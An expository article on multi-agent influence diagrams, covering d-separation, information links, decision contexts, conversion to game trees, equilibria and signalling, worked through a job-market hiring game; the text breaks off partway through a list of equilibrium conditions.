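# Influence diagrams for multi-agent sequential decisions: what each agent knows, infers and selects

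## What an influence diagram is, and how it came to represent several agents

An influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph. Its nodes stand for uncertain events, choices and payoffs. Its arrows show which of these depend on which, and what the decision-maker knows when choosing. Decision analysts invented the diagram in the mid-1970s for problems with a single decision-maker. A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, keeps the same kinds of node and labels each choice and payoff with the agent it belongs to. It represents a game, meaning a situation in which one agent's payoff can depend on other agents' choices.

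### A worker, a degree and an employer

A worker is either hard-working or lazy, each with probability 1/2. The worker knows which, and decides whether to take a university degree. An employer sees whether the worker has a degree but not the worker's temperament, then hires or rejects the worker. The job is worth 5 to the worker. Taking the degree lowers the worker's payoff by 2 if they are hard-working and by 6 if they are lazy, because a lazy student finds the workload harder. The employer gets 4 for hiring a hard-working worker, −6 for hiring a lazy one and 0 for rejecting either.

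The story goes back to the economist Michael Spence's model of the job market. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, tell it with an algorithm that hires on the company's behalf. The payoffs above are illustrative and not theirs. They give eight possible outcomes:

| Temperament | Degree | Employer's choice | Worker gets | Employer gets |
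|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard-working | yes | hire | 3 | 4 |
| hard-working | yes | reject | −2 | 0 |
| hard-working | no | hire | 5 | 4 |
| hard-working | no | reject | 0 | 0 |
| lazy | yes | hire | −1 | −6 |
| lazy | yes | reject | −6 | 0 |
| lazy | no | hire | 5 | −6 |
| lazy | no | reject | 0 | 0 |

The diagram for this game has five nodes. Nobody in the game chooses Temperament, so it is a chance node, drawn by convention as an oval. The worker's choice, Degree, and the employer's choice, Hire, are decision nodes, drawn as rectangles. Each agent's payoff is a utility node, drawn as a diamond. In a printed diagram, colour usually shows which agent each decision and utility node belongs to.

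Seven arrows connect them. Five are solid, which means that the quantity at the arrow's head depends on the quantity at its tail. Three of these run into the worker's payoff, from Temperament, Degree and Hire, and two run into the employer's payoff, from Temperament and Hire. The other two arrows are dotted and end at decisions, one running from Temperament to Degree and the other from Degree to Hire. A dotted arrow is an information link, which means that the agent observes the value at the arrow's tail before deciding.

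Much of the diagram's meaning is in its missing arrows. The diagram represents the employer's ignorance of temperament simply by having no arrow from Temperament to Hire. It also has no arrow from Degree to the employer's payoff, because in this story a degree doesn't make anyone more productive and is useful to the employer only as evidence. Anyone who thinks universities teach useful skills can add that arrow, which makes the disagreement visible in the diagram.

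There is also no arrow from Hire back to Degree, because the worker does not observe the employer's choice. The worker surely considers what the employer will do, but the diagram has no arrows for expectations, which have to be worked out in the analysis.

### Bayesian networks and the factorised joint distribution

An influence diagram without its decisions and payoffs is a Bayesian network, a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Temperament has no parents, so its table is a single row, 1/2 and 1/2.

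The tables together fix the probability of every complete course of events. One multiplies them:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This is the factorised joint distribution. To apply it to the hiring game one must first fill in the two decisions with some pattern of behaviour. Suppose that hard workers always take the degree, that lazy workers take it one time in four, and that the employer hires every graduate and nobody else. Then

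P(lazy, degree, hire) = P(lazy) × P(degree | lazy) × P(hire | degree) = 1/2 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/8.

The last factor depends on Degree but not Temperament, because Degree is Hire's only parent. An arbitrary distribution over three yes-or-no quantities takes seven numbers to specify. The factorised one takes five, with one for Temperament, two for Degree and two for Hire. With thirty such quantities and a few parents each, the factorised distribution takes a few hundred numbers instead of about a billion.

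The multiplication works only if no trail of arrows leads from a node back to itself. Some real processes seem circular. Prices and quantities, for instance, depend on each other. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, handles this case by using separate price and quantity nodes for each time period.

A missing arrow makes a much stronger claim than a present one, because some independence must then hold whatever the probabilities are. An arrow only allows for a dependence. In Shachter's example, the results of two coin spins together determine a prize, so arrows run from both spins to the prize. But if both coins are fair and the prize goes to a matching pair, seeing one coin doesn't change the chance of winning. The handbook appendix *Influence Diagrams* records that by 2004 Ronald Howard, one of the inventors of the influence diagram, was using the word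 "relevance" for these relations. "Relevance" suits the arrows of a Bayesian network better than "influence", since one event can be informative about another without causing it.

### When an observation makes other things independent

A graphical test called d-separation shows which independences follow from the arrows. The rest of the theory relies on it heavily, first to determine what an agent can learn from an observation and later to determine whether one decision matters to another. To apply the test, one traces every path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows while tracing, and checks whether the observed variables block each path. Only three patterns can occur at a node in the middle of a path.

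In a chain, A → B → C, observing B blocks the path. Shachter's example is a stock whose value tomorrow depends on its value today, which depended on its value yesterday. Once today's value is known, yesterday's value gives no further information about tomorrow's. In the hiring game, Temperament → Degree → Hire is a chain, so hard-working and lazy graduates have the same chance of being hired, however the two agents behave. When the degree is not observed, temperament and hiring will often be correlated.

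In a fork, A ← B → C, observing B also blocks the path. The standard illustration is bidding for oil leases. The true value of a lease affects every company's estimate of it, and so every company's bid. If the value were known, the bids would be independent, barring collusion. Because it is unknown, each rival's bid is evidence about it. According to Shachter, Friedman's 1956 model of contract bidding was accepted for many years, though its mathematics implicitly assumed that a company that knows its own bid learns nothing more about the value from its competitors' bids. Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the mistake in 1971, by which time it had cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars in leases on the Gulf Coast. Winning an auction is evidence that one has bid too much, an effect now known as the winner's curse.

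In a collider, A → B ← C, observing B instead opens a path that is otherwise blocked. For example, a guest who is allergic to cats starts sneezing at a friend's house and fears a cold. The guest then notices scratches on the furniture, which suggest a cat. Colds and allergic reactions to cats are unrelated, but given the sneezing, evidence for one makes the other less likely.

Observing a descendant of a collider is also enough to make the collider's parents dependent. Suppose an employer hires graduates half of the time, and graduates include both kinds of worker. Given the degree, temperament and hiring are independent. An outsider then hears that the employer took no loss on a particular graduate. If the outsider next learns that this graduate was hired, the graduate must be hard-working, whereas a rejected graduate could still be either kind. The news about the loss is a consequence of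 the employer's payoff, where the arrows from Temperament and Hire meet, so hearing it makes temperament and hiring dependent.

A set W of observed nodes blocks a path if the path contains either a chain or fork whose middle node is in W, or a collider that is not in W and has no descendants in W. A node's descendants are the nodes that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards. If W blocks every path between two nodes, W d-separates them, and they are independent given W, whatever the numbers in the tables.

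Hammond and colleagues apply the rule to the two payoffs in the hiring game. Each of the six paths between them leaves the employer's payoff through Temperament or Hire, the only nodes with arrows into it, and that node is the middle of a fork or a chain on the path. Observing Temperament and Hire therefore blocks all six paths. This is expected because those two facts already determine the employer's payoff, but the test shows it without using any payoff values. Computers can run such a test quickly. Shachter's own procedure, Bayes-Ball, takes time proportional to the size of the network.

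### The formal definition

A MAID is a triple (N, V, E), where N is a finite set of agents, V is a set of nodes, and E is a set of arrows between nodes that form no cycle. The nodes divide into chance nodes X, decision nodes D and utility nodes U. Each decision node and each utility node belongs to exactly one agent, and agent i has decision nodes Dⁱ and utility nodes Uⁱ. No arrow leaves a utility node.

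Calculating anything with this graph also requires a finite list of possible values for each chance and decision node, a conditional probability table for each chance node, and, for each utility node, a function that turns the values of its parents into a payoff. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) includes these in the definition of a diagram. Hammond and colleagues call the bare graph a "diagram" and the graph with these additions a "model". The distinction matters for claims that are meant to hold for every game with a given graph.

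*Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) explains that decision nodes have no conditional probability tables because the agents choose their values. For each decision, the agent supplies a decision rule, which gives a probability distribution over the options for each combination of observations the agent might have. A decision rule has the same form as a conditional probability table, so once every decision has one, the decisions behave like chance nodes and the diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network, called the induced Bayesian network. The calculation of 1/8 above used this step.

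An agent may own several utility nodes, and its total payoff is their sum. In the hiring game, the worker's payoff divides into the value of the job, which depends only on Hire, and the cost of the degree, which depends on Temperament and Degree. Using a separate utility node for each part replaces one table of eight entries with a table of two and a table of four.

If π stands for a policy profile, meaning the decision rules of all the agents together, then agent i's expected payoff is

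EUᵢ(π) = the sum, over each utility node U in Uⁱ and each combination pa of values of U's parents, of P^π(pa) × U(pa),

where P^π is the probability in the induced Bayesian network.

### Game trees and equilibrium

Before such diagrams existed, people usually drew a game with sequential moves in extensive form, which is a tree. Each branching point belongs to an agent or to chance, each branch is a possible move, and each endpoint lists a payoff for every agent. In the hiring game, chance first determines whether the worker is hard-working or lazy. The worker then chooses between two options, and so does the employer, so the tree has four positions for the employer and eight endpoints.

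To show what the employer does not know, the tree also needs information sets. An information set is a group of positions that the agent who moves there cannot tell apart, so the agent must behave the same way at all of them. The employer has two. One contains the positions "hard-working with a degree" and "lazy with a degree", and the other contains the two positions without a degree. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives a military example in which a state threatens retaliation and an adversary has to decide whether to attack without knowing if the threat is a bluff. The position where the threat is real and the position where it is a bluff form one information set.

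A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile in which no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own policy. Suppose that hard workers take the degree, lazy workers do not, and the employer hires only graduates. A hard worker gets 3 and would get 0 without the degree. A lazy worker gets 0 and would be hired with the degree, but would then get 5 − 6 = −1. The employer would give up 4 by rejecting a graduate and lose 6 by hiring a non-graduate. So this is an equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 1.5 for the worker and 2 for the employer.

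There is another equilibrium, in which nobody takes a degree and the employer rejects everybody. No agent gains by changing strategy alone. Taking a degree would only lower the worker's payoff, and hiring from the whole pool would give the employer an average payoff of 1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 6 = −1. The diagram is the same for both equilibria because it represents the game without specifying how the agents will play it.

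### From decision analysis to games

Shachter notes that people usually credit the idea of factorising a probability distribution along a directed graph to Wright, in papers of 1921 and 1934, and to Good in 1961. The first full description of influence diagrams came out of decision analysis, a branch of engineering that helps organisations with hard choices. In 1976 Howard, James Matheson and three colleagues at SRI International in California wrote a report called "Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis" for the US defence research agency DARPA. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), the reprint of a paper from around 1980, presents the diagram as formal enough for a computer to process and simple enough for people without technical training to follow.

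They wanted to replace the decision tree, the one-person version of the game tree. Their 2005 paper, *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, mentions awkward manipulations of decision trees and of "nature's trees". The hiring game shows the same awkwardness. Temperament comes before the degree, so it is natural to state the probability of a degree given the temperament. But the employer learns about the degree first, so a tree drawn from the employer's point of view has to branch on the degree first and use the probability of a temperament given the degree. An influence diagram shows the order of events and the order of learning in one picture, with solid arrows for dependences and dotted arrows for information.

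The other complaint about decision trees was their size. Each variable adds a layer of branches, which multiplies the number of endpoints. Influence diagrams at first only partly helped, because analysts used them to set up a problem and then converted them into decision trees to solve it. Ross Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) made this conversion unnecessary with an algorithm that works directly on the diagram and returns the best policy for its decisions.

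Koller and Milch report that the same paper recognised that such diagrams might represent several agents, but that the idea then seems to have been neglected for some time. Several people took it up around 2000. La Mura (2000), in *Game Networks*, proposed a closely related diagram whose nodes represent the moves of the agents and of nature. Directed arcs show probabilistic dependence and what each agent observes, much as in a MAID, but there are no utility nodes. Undirected arcs between moves show how they jointly affect an agent's payoff.

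La Mura's example has the same structure as the hiring game. A man who is either strong or weak orders beer or quiche in a pub, and a bully who sees the order decides whether to pick a fight. Specifying the payoffs takes 16 numbers in the game tree and 8 in the game network. The hiring game also takes 16 in a tree, and its MAID takes 12, or 10 with the worker's payoff in two parts. La Mura stresses that a network is easy to alter. Adding a third player who reacts to the fight leaves most of the network unchanged, whereas changing a few details in a tree usually means writing out the whole game again. La Mura proves that every finite extensive-form game has a representation of this kind, but the proof treats each player's entire strategy as one simultaneous move, so it doesn't guarantee that the network will be small.

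Koller and Milch gave the multi-agent diagram the form that later work has mostly followed, first in a 2001 paper and then in a longer version in *Games and Economic Behavior* (Koller and Milch, 2003). In their introductory example, Alice wants a sea view from a patio she may build, and considers poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree. Bob can see that the tree is sick but not why, and may call a tree doctor. Before Alice decides whether to build the patio, she sees whether the doctor comes, but not how the tree is doing. A small diagram represents all three decisions, with a few dotted arrows showing the different information available for each.

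Another example illustrates how much more compact the diagram can be than a game tree. A road is being built through empty land, and each plot's owner must decide what to build when the road reaches it. Each owner knows privately what the plot is suited to and sees only what stands immediately to the north, on both sides of the road. No decision in the diagram has more than three arrows into it, so the diagram grows in proportion to the number of owners, while the game tree grows exponentially. With only four owners, three types of building and three kinds of suitability, the tree has 3⁸ = 6,561 endpoints.

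Koller and Milch object that La Mura's notion of independence between decisions has no direction. In the road example, an owner may need to anticipate the neighbour to the south, but that neighbour will see the owner's finished building and so has no need to anticipate the owner. An undirected relation cannot represent this difference, which Koller and Milch's method for finding equilibria depends on.

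They also acknowledged that a naive diagram can be exponentially larger than the tree for the same game. In many games an early move determines which later decisions arise. A tree can stop or branch differently at that point, but a naive diagram has to keep every node throughout. Hammond and colleagues later described a conversion from trees to diagrams whose result is never larger than the original tree, though they still grant that trees are sometimes the better choice for such games.

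## What each agent knows: arrows into decisions

The information links into a decision show everything the agent observes before choosing, and in Koller and Milch's definition the choice can depend only on those observations. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same definition.

The only arrow into Hire comes from Degree, so the employer can treat graduates differently from non-graduates but cannot treat a hard-working graduate differently from a lazy one. The employer may still be able to infer a graduate's temperament. If only hard workers take degrees, for example, it can conclude that every graduate is hard-working. A missing information link means only that the agent doesn't observe the fact, and doesn't determine how much it can infer. An agent can also ignore what it observes, as an employer does if it sees who has a degree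 but rejects everybody.

Information links are not transitive. If the worker sees Temperament and the employer sees Degree, it doesn't follow that the employer sees Temperament. This is true even when the same agent makes both decisions. Influence diagrams for one decision-maker usually have a "no forgetting" rule, as in *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013), so that whatever the decision-maker knew at one decision carries over to the next. A MAID has no such rule, so giving an agent perfect recall requires drawing the extra arrows.

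### Decision contexts

A decision context is one particular combination of values of everything an agent observes at a decision. The hiring game has four, two for each decision:

| Decision | What the agent observes | Decision contexts | Deterministic decision rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Temperament | hard-working; lazy | always study; never study; study only if hard-working; study only if lazy |
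| Hire | Degree | degree; no degree | hire everyone; hire nobody; hire only graduates; hire only non-graduates |

An agent with m options and k contexts has mᵏ deterministic rules, so a few extra arrows can make a decision much more complicated. In Koller and Milch's road example, an owner choosing among three types of building may observe three variables with three values each. The owner then has 27 contexts and more than seven trillion deterministic rules.

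A decision rule has to cover every context, including those that never come up under the policies in force. In the equilibrium where nobody takes a degree, the employer never meets a graduate. But the employer's rule for graduates still matters, because a hard worker who expected graduates to get the job would take one.

Adding or removing an information link changes the game, even if every probability and payoff stays the same. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* makes the same point about single-person decisions. Suppose the employer could observe temperament as well as the degree. The Hire decision would then have four contexts and 16 deterministic rules. The employer would hire hard workers and reject lazy ones whatever their education, so nobody would study. The worker's expected payoff would be 2.5, up from 1.5 in the equilibrium where hard workers study to get the job. The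 employer's would be 2 in both cases.

### Three things that "knowing" can mean

Information links represent knowledge of a variable's value. The diagram has no arrows for agents "knowing" each other's policies or the game.

The worker would like to know the employer's policy, but an arrow from Hire to Degree would reveal only one hiring decision, not the rule behind it. It would also form a cycle with the arrow from Degree to Hire. Analysts instead assume that the agents are in equilibrium, and so respond as if they knew each other's policies. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) notes that game theorists traditionally present a game as an object to be solved and leave the solution procedure out of the representation.

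What an agent can infer from an observation depends heavily on this assumption. In one equilibrium of the hiring game, an applicant without a degree is certainly lazy. In the other, the applicant has an even chance of being hard-working. The employer makes the same observation in both cases, and the diagram does not determine which conclusion to draw.

Brandenburger and Aumann (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, showed that two players' expectations about each other form an equilibrium if each knows the payoffs, that the other is rational, and what the other expects. Game theorists had thought players needed to know more, but even this is a lot to expect of a worker and an employer who have never met.

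An employer can also publish a binding policy in advance. The diagram can then represent the policy as the value of a decision node called Rule, whose options are the employer's four rules in the table, with an arrow from Rule to Degree. Hire becomes a chance node that applies the rule to the applicant. If the rule is to hire only graduates, hard workers study, lazy workers don't, and the employer's expected utility is 2. Under any other rule nobody studies, so the employer gets −1 if it hires everyone or only non-graduates, and 0 if it hires nobody. As long as workers respond sensibly to the rule they see, the employer does best to announce that it will hire only graduates.

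Finally, the agents need to know the game, which is the diagram with its probabilities and payoffs. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) explains that the usual assumption is that the diagram describes reality and is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under this assumption, the employer knows that half of all workers are lazy and that a degree lowers a lazy worker's payoff by 6. The employer also knows that the worker has observed their own temperament, because the diagram includes an arrow from Temperament to Degree.

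Agents can have common knowledge of the diagram and still be uncertain about the game, because that uncertainty can often become part of the diagram. Suppose the employer doesn't know whether a degree lowers a lazy worker's payoff by 6 or 4. One can add a chance node for this amount, with arrows into the worker's payoff and Degree but not into Hire. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this way of treating uncertainty about a game as uncertainty about an unobserved variable within it. It requires the agents to start from the same probabilities for the possible amounts. Modelling agents who are wrong about the game requires separate subjective diagrams, which Foxabbott and colleagues develop.

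### Simultaneous moves, private information and public announcements

Two moves count as simultaneous if neither agent observes anything about the other's move before choosing. In an example from Hammond and colleagues' 2021 paper, the security agencies of two governments each decide whether to launch a cyber-attack on the other. Arrows run from both decisions to both payoffs, but no arrow connects the decisions. In another of their examples, two self-driving taxis each choose whether to wait outside an expensive hotel or a cheap one. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped, so an arrow runs from the first taxi's decision to the second's.

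Clock time doesn't affect whether two moves count as simultaneous. If the employer stopped looking at applicants' education, the arrow from Degree to Hire would disappear. The two moves would then count as simultaneous, even though the worker spends three years at university before the employer decides.

Private information is a chance node with an arrow into only one agent's decisions, like Temperament in the hiring game. Koller and Milch give the example of a card game in which one player sees a card and decides whether to bet. The other player sees the bet but not the card, and then decides whether to bet too. The information links follow the same pattern as in the hiring game, with the card in place of the temperament and the first bet in place of the degree.

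A public announcement needs arrows into the decisions of everyone who hears it. Suppose that before making their decisions, the worker and the employer both read a newspaper report that a recession is coming. Arrows then run from the report to Degree and to Hire. Because the diagram is common knowledge, each agent also knows that the other has read the report. The diagram would look the same if each had instead received a private letter with the same contents.

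If the employer may have missed the news, the diagram needs another chance node for what reached the employer, with "nothing" as one of its values. The arrow into Hire then starts from that node instead of from the report. If one of the agents makes the announcement, the announcement is a decision node, and the audience has to consider why the agent made it.

### Turning a diagram into a game tree

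Koller and Milch give a procedure for turning any MAID into an extensive-form game. They adapted it from Judea Pearl's method for turning an influence diagram into a decision tree.

1. Keep every decision variable, and every chance variable that some agent observes before a decision.
2. Put these variables in an order that respects the arrows. If a path of arrows leads from one variable to another, the variable at the start of the path comes earlier.
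3. Build the tree by branching on each variable in turn. Label each position with the values on the way to it.
4. Put two positions for the same decision into one information set exactly when their labels agree on everything the agent observes at that decision.
5. At each chance position, calculate the probability of each branch given the position's label.
6. At each endpoint, calculate every agent's expected payoff given the endpoint's label.

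In the hiring game, the worker observes Temperament, so the tree includes it along with the two decisions. The arrows allow only the order Temperament, Degree, Hire. Branching in that order gives the eight-endpoint tree already described.

Step 4 produces the information sets. The worker's two positions stay separate because they differ in temperament, which the worker observes. The employer's four positions fall into two pairs because the employer observes only Degree. Each information set in the tree corresponds to one decision context in the diagram. The probabilities at the root are 1/2 and 1/2, taken from the table for Temperament. Each endpoint's label gives all three values, so the payoffs need no further calculation.

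The last two steps take more work when the tree omits a variable. In one variant, the worker doesn't know their own temperament, but a teacher sends the employer a reference, which is favourable for 80% of hard workers and 40% of lazy ones. The worker sees nothing before choosing, while the employer sees both the reference and the degree. Nobody observes Temperament, so the tree has branches only for Reference, Degree and Hire.

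The probability of a favourable reference is 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.6. Of the workers who get one, 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 are hard-working, so hiring one gives the employer an expected payoff of 2/3 × 4 − 1/3 × 6 = 2/3. After an unfavourable reference, only a quarter of workers are hard-working, and the expected payoff from hiring one is 1/4 × 4 − 3/4 × 6 = −3.5.

Step 5 can be carried out before anyone has chosen a policy. Decisions have no probabilities until then, but Koller and Milch show that any decision rules will do for this calculation, as long as they give every option a positive probability. If a decision comes before the chance variable in the order, the position's label already includes the choice and everything the agent observed when making it, so the rule makes no difference. If the decision comes later, it cannot affect the chance variable, and the label contains no evidence about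 the decision. In the variant with the reference, for example, the probability of a favourable reference is 0.6 however many workers take degrees.

Hammond and colleagues also describe a fuller tree that branches on every chance variable, observed or not. For the variant with the reference, this tree has 16 endpoints, compared with 8 in the smaller tree. It keeps the dependences between the variables, which the smaller tree may lose. The smaller tree is enough to compute equilibria, so their software produces that one and can pass it to Gambit, a widely used program for solving games.

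### One diagram, several trees

In the variant with the reference, no path of arrows connects Reference and Degree, so either can come first in the tree. If Reference comes first, the worker has two positions, which form a single information set because the worker doesn't see the reference. If Degree comes first, the worker has one position, at the root. The agents have the same options, information and payoffs in both trees.

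A diagram fixes only a partial order of events, so Hammond and colleagues convert it into a set of trees, one for each order that the arrows allow. The diagram of the cyber-attack game treats the two agencies alike, but each of the game's two trees puts one agency first and uses an information set to hide that agency's move from the other.

The order of decisions can matter in single-person diagrams that follow the no-forgetting rule. Nielsen and Jensen (1999), in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, study diagrams that leave the order of some decisions open. Under no forgetting, moving an observation earlier can make it available to more decisions, so two orders may give the decision-maker different information. Nielsen and Jensen count such a diagram as well defined only if all permitted orders lead to the same optimal strategies. This problem doesn't arise in a MAID, where the arrows into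 a decision show everything the agent observes, whatever the order of the tree. A game whose order of moves depends on what happens during play is harder to represent and needs a richer notation.

### Turning a tree into a diagram

Converting a tree to a diagram requires information that the tree doesn't contain. In the hiring tree, the worker decides about the degree at two positions, one for each temperament. A person who knows the story can tell that both positions concern the same choice, but the tree doesn't show this. Hammond and colleagues call a group of positions or information sets that represent one real-world variable an intervention set. If the modeller supplies these sets, the worker's two positions become the single node Degree, and the employer's two information sets become the single node Hire. Without them, the conversion still works but produces four decision nodes instead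 of two. For a given choice of intervention sets, each tree converts to exactly one diagram.

The procedure finds the information links by comparing all the paths that lead to an information set. It keeps an arrow from each earlier variable whose value is the same on every path. Two paths, "hard-working, degree" and "lazy, degree", lead to the employer's information set for graduates. Degree has the same value on both paths and Temperament does not, so Hire gets an arrow from Degree alone.

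The diagram can have decision contexts that don't exist in the tree. Suppose that workers without a degree cannot apply for the job, so the game ends for them with a utility of 0 for both agents. Graduates take an exam, and the employer sees whether they pass before deciding. In this tree the employer has only two information sets, "pass" and "fail". In the diagram, every node must have a value even when the game ends early, so the exam node needs a third value, "no exam". Hire has arrows from Degree and the exam, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 contexts.

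Three of the four contexts missing from the tree are impossible, such as passing the exam without a degree. The fourth, no degree and no exam, can occur, but both agents get 0 there whatever the employer's rule prescribes. Hammond and colleagues call a context null if it is impossible or if every agent always gets 0 in it. The conversion assigns payoffs of 0 in the missing contexts so that choices there affect no one. The employer has four deterministic strategies in the tree and 2⁶ = 64 in the diagram. The 64 fall into four groups of 16, and strategies in the same group differ only in null contexts.

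### What the conversions preserve

Hammond et al. (2021) call a tree and a diagram equivalent if each strategy profile in the tree corresponds to one group of policy profiles in the diagram and gives every agent the same expected payoff as any profile in that group. Policy profiles can belong to the same group only if they differ solely in null contexts. Hammond et al. prove that converting a tree to a diagram, or a diagram to a tree, produces an equivalent game. Koller and Milch had shown in 2001 that any policy profile gives the same payoffs in a diagram and in the tree made from it.

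Nash equilibria therefore carry over from the tree to the diagram and back. If every profile has the same payoffs in both, an agent who can gain by deviating in one can also gain in the other. Hammond and colleagues prove the same for trembling-hand perfect equilibria, which are roughly those that remain equilibria when agents occasionally choose an option by mistake.

A subgame is a part of a game that one can solve separately, and an equilibrium is subgame perfect if the agents' policies also form an equilibrium in every subgame. Every equilibrium that is subgame perfect in the diagram is also subgame perfect in the tree. The diagram may have more subgames, however, so an equilibrium can be subgame perfect in the tree but not in the diagram.

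A variation on the hiring game from Hammond and colleagues' 2023 paper illustrates the difference. In this version, the employer gets 4 for hiring a graduate and −6 for hiring anyone else, whatever their temperament. If nobody studies and the employer rejects everybody, neither agent can gain by changing its own policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on the employer rejecting any graduate who did apply, which would mean giving up 4.

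The employer cannot tell which temperament it is dealing with, so its information sets join the two halves of the tree, and the tree has no smaller subgames. The equilibrium therefore counts as subgame perfect in the tree. The diagram has no arrow from Temperament to the employer's payoff, so one can solve the employer's decision about a graduate separately. The best choice is to hire, so the equilibrium is not subgame perfect in the diagram.

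## What each agent infers: beliefs computed from observations and policies

The employer in the hiring game cannot see temperament, but its choice depends on how likely it thinks a graduate is to be hard-working. A MAID has no node for this belief. Once every agent has a policy, the diagram becomes an induced Bayesian network, and the employer's belief is a conditional probability in that network. In their 2021 paper, Hammond and colleagues leave such beliefs implicit in the induced distribution.

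### Computing a belief

Let D be a decision, pa one of its decision contexts, and x a possible value of some unobserved variable. Under the policy profile π, the agent's posterior belief is

P^π(x | pa) = P^π(x, pa) / P^π(pa).

The numerator is the probability that the variable has the value x and the agent observes pa, and the denominator is the probability that the agent observes pa. Each is the sum of the probabilities of all the courses of events that fit its description.

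Suppose hard workers take the degree with probability 0.9 and lazy workers with probability 0.3. A worker is then a hard-working graduate with probability 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45 and a lazy graduate with probability 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.15, so

P(hard-working | degree) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

If p is the probability that an applicant is hard-working, hiring gives the employer an expected payoff of 4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6. Rejecting gives 0, so the employer should hire when p is at least 0.6. For a graduate, p is 0.75, so hiring gives an expected payoff of 1.5. For a worker without a degree, p is 0.05/0.40 = 0.125, so the employer should reject them.

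Now suppose lazy workers take the degree with probability 0.7. The probability that a graduate is hard-working falls to 0.45/0.80, or about 0.56. Hiring a graduate would lose 0.375 on average, so the employer should reject everybody. The diagram, the payoffs and the employer's observation have not changed, but the best choice is reversed because lazy workers behave differently.

The belief about graduates depends on the two rates only through their ratio. Rates of 0.09 and 0.03 also give 0.75, although graduates are then much rarer. With equal numbers of hard and lazy workers, the employer should hire graduates if hard workers are at least 1.5 times as likely as lazy ones to study.

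The calculation works for any policies, whether or not they form an equilibrium. A lazy worker who cared only about the payoffs in the table would never study, since the degree lowers their payoff by 6 and the job raises it by only 5. An employer might still find from its records that 30% of lazy workers study.

An analyst who instead assumes that the agents play an equilibrium may get several answers to a question about probabilities. Hammond and colleagues (2023) define the answer as the set of values given by each equilibrium in which the observation can occur. In the hiring game, the probability that a worker without a degree is hard-working is either 0 or 1/2, depending on the equilibrium. For a worker with a degree, it is always 1, because the equilibria in which nobody studies are excluded.

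The paper's version of the game has cheaper degrees and three kinds of equilibrium: nobody studies, some hard workers study, or everybody studies. Seeing one worker at university rules out the equilibria in which nobody studies. Learning that this worker would have gone regardless of temperament leaves only the equilibria in which everybody studies. Observing an agent's policy can therefore reveal more than observing its action.

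### Signalling and the path through the collider

An agent signals when its choice gives another agent evidence about the first agent's private information. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, notes that revealing and concealing information can explain actions that would otherwise seem irrational. To get the job, a hard worker in the hiring game pays 2 for a degree that teaches nothing useful.

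The d-separation test shows why the employer needs to know the worker's policy. Add a node called Study rule, which represents the worker's decision rule, with an arrow into Degree. Two paths from it to the employer's payoff need checking:

Study rule → Degree → Hire → employer's payoff

Study rule → Degree ← Temperament → employer's payoff

The employer has observed Degree and is comparing the options at Hire. Observing Degree blocks the path through Hire, where Degree is the middle of a chain, but opens the path through Temperament at Degree, which is a collider there. Temperament also leaves that path open, because it is the middle of a fork and the employer hasn't observed it. All the other paths are blocked by the worker's payoff, a collider that the employer hasn't observed.

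The reasoning is the same as with the sneezing guest. A worker might have a degree because of temperament or because workers generally study. If even lazy workers usually study, that general habit explains the degree, and the employer learns little about temperament. Koller and Milch make the same point about their card game, in which a player who sees a bet needs to know the bettor's rule to infer anything about the card. This is an example of strategic relevance, the relation they use to find which decisions depend on others.

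If the employer also observes temperament, the path is blocked at the fork. Once the employer has seen that a graduate is hard-working, the probability that they are is 0.45/0.45 = 1. Changing how often lazy workers study doesn't alter that probability, so the employer no longer needs to know the worker's policy, and the degree adds no further information.

Partial evidence about temperament leaves the path open. Suppose the employer also sees the teacher's reference, which is favourable for 80% of hard workers and 40% of lazy ones. The reference and the degree are independent given temperament, so the employer can multiply their effects on the odds. If lazy workers study with probability 0.7, the odds that a worker with a degree is hard-working are 9 to 7. A favourable reference doubles them to 18 to 7, a probability of 0.72, so the employer should hire. After an unfavourable reference,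 the probability is 0.3. If lazy workers study with probability 0.3 instead, the probability is about 0.86 after a favourable reference and 0.5 after an unfavourable one, so the worker's policy still affects the belief.

A degree also stops being a signal if temperament has no effect on who gets one. Hammond and colleagues (2023) consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university. The employer's belief about a graduate then stays at 1/2. In their version of the game, an average worker is worth hiring, so the employer hires everyone, but with the payoffs used here it would reject everyone.

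### When an observation has probability zero

In the equilibrium where nobody takes a degree, the formula for the employer's belief about a graduate gives 0/0, so it does not determine what the employer should believe or do if a graduate applies.

Nash equilibrium doesn't require an agent's choices to be optimal in contexts that never arise, since those choices have no effect on anyone's expected payoff. Koller and Milch therefore test a decision rule for optimality only in contexts with positive probability. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents may have arbitrarily bad rules in the remaining contexts.

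Game theorists fill the gap by making beliefs part of the solution. *Deception by Design* (2015), which applies signalling games to network defence, defines a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as a set of strategies together with the receiver's beliefs after each possible message. In the hiring game, the messages are a degree and no degree. The definition has three conditions:

1. Each type of sender chooses what is best for it, given the receiver's strategy.
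2. The receiver's response to every message is best given its beliefs, even if no sender ever sends that message.
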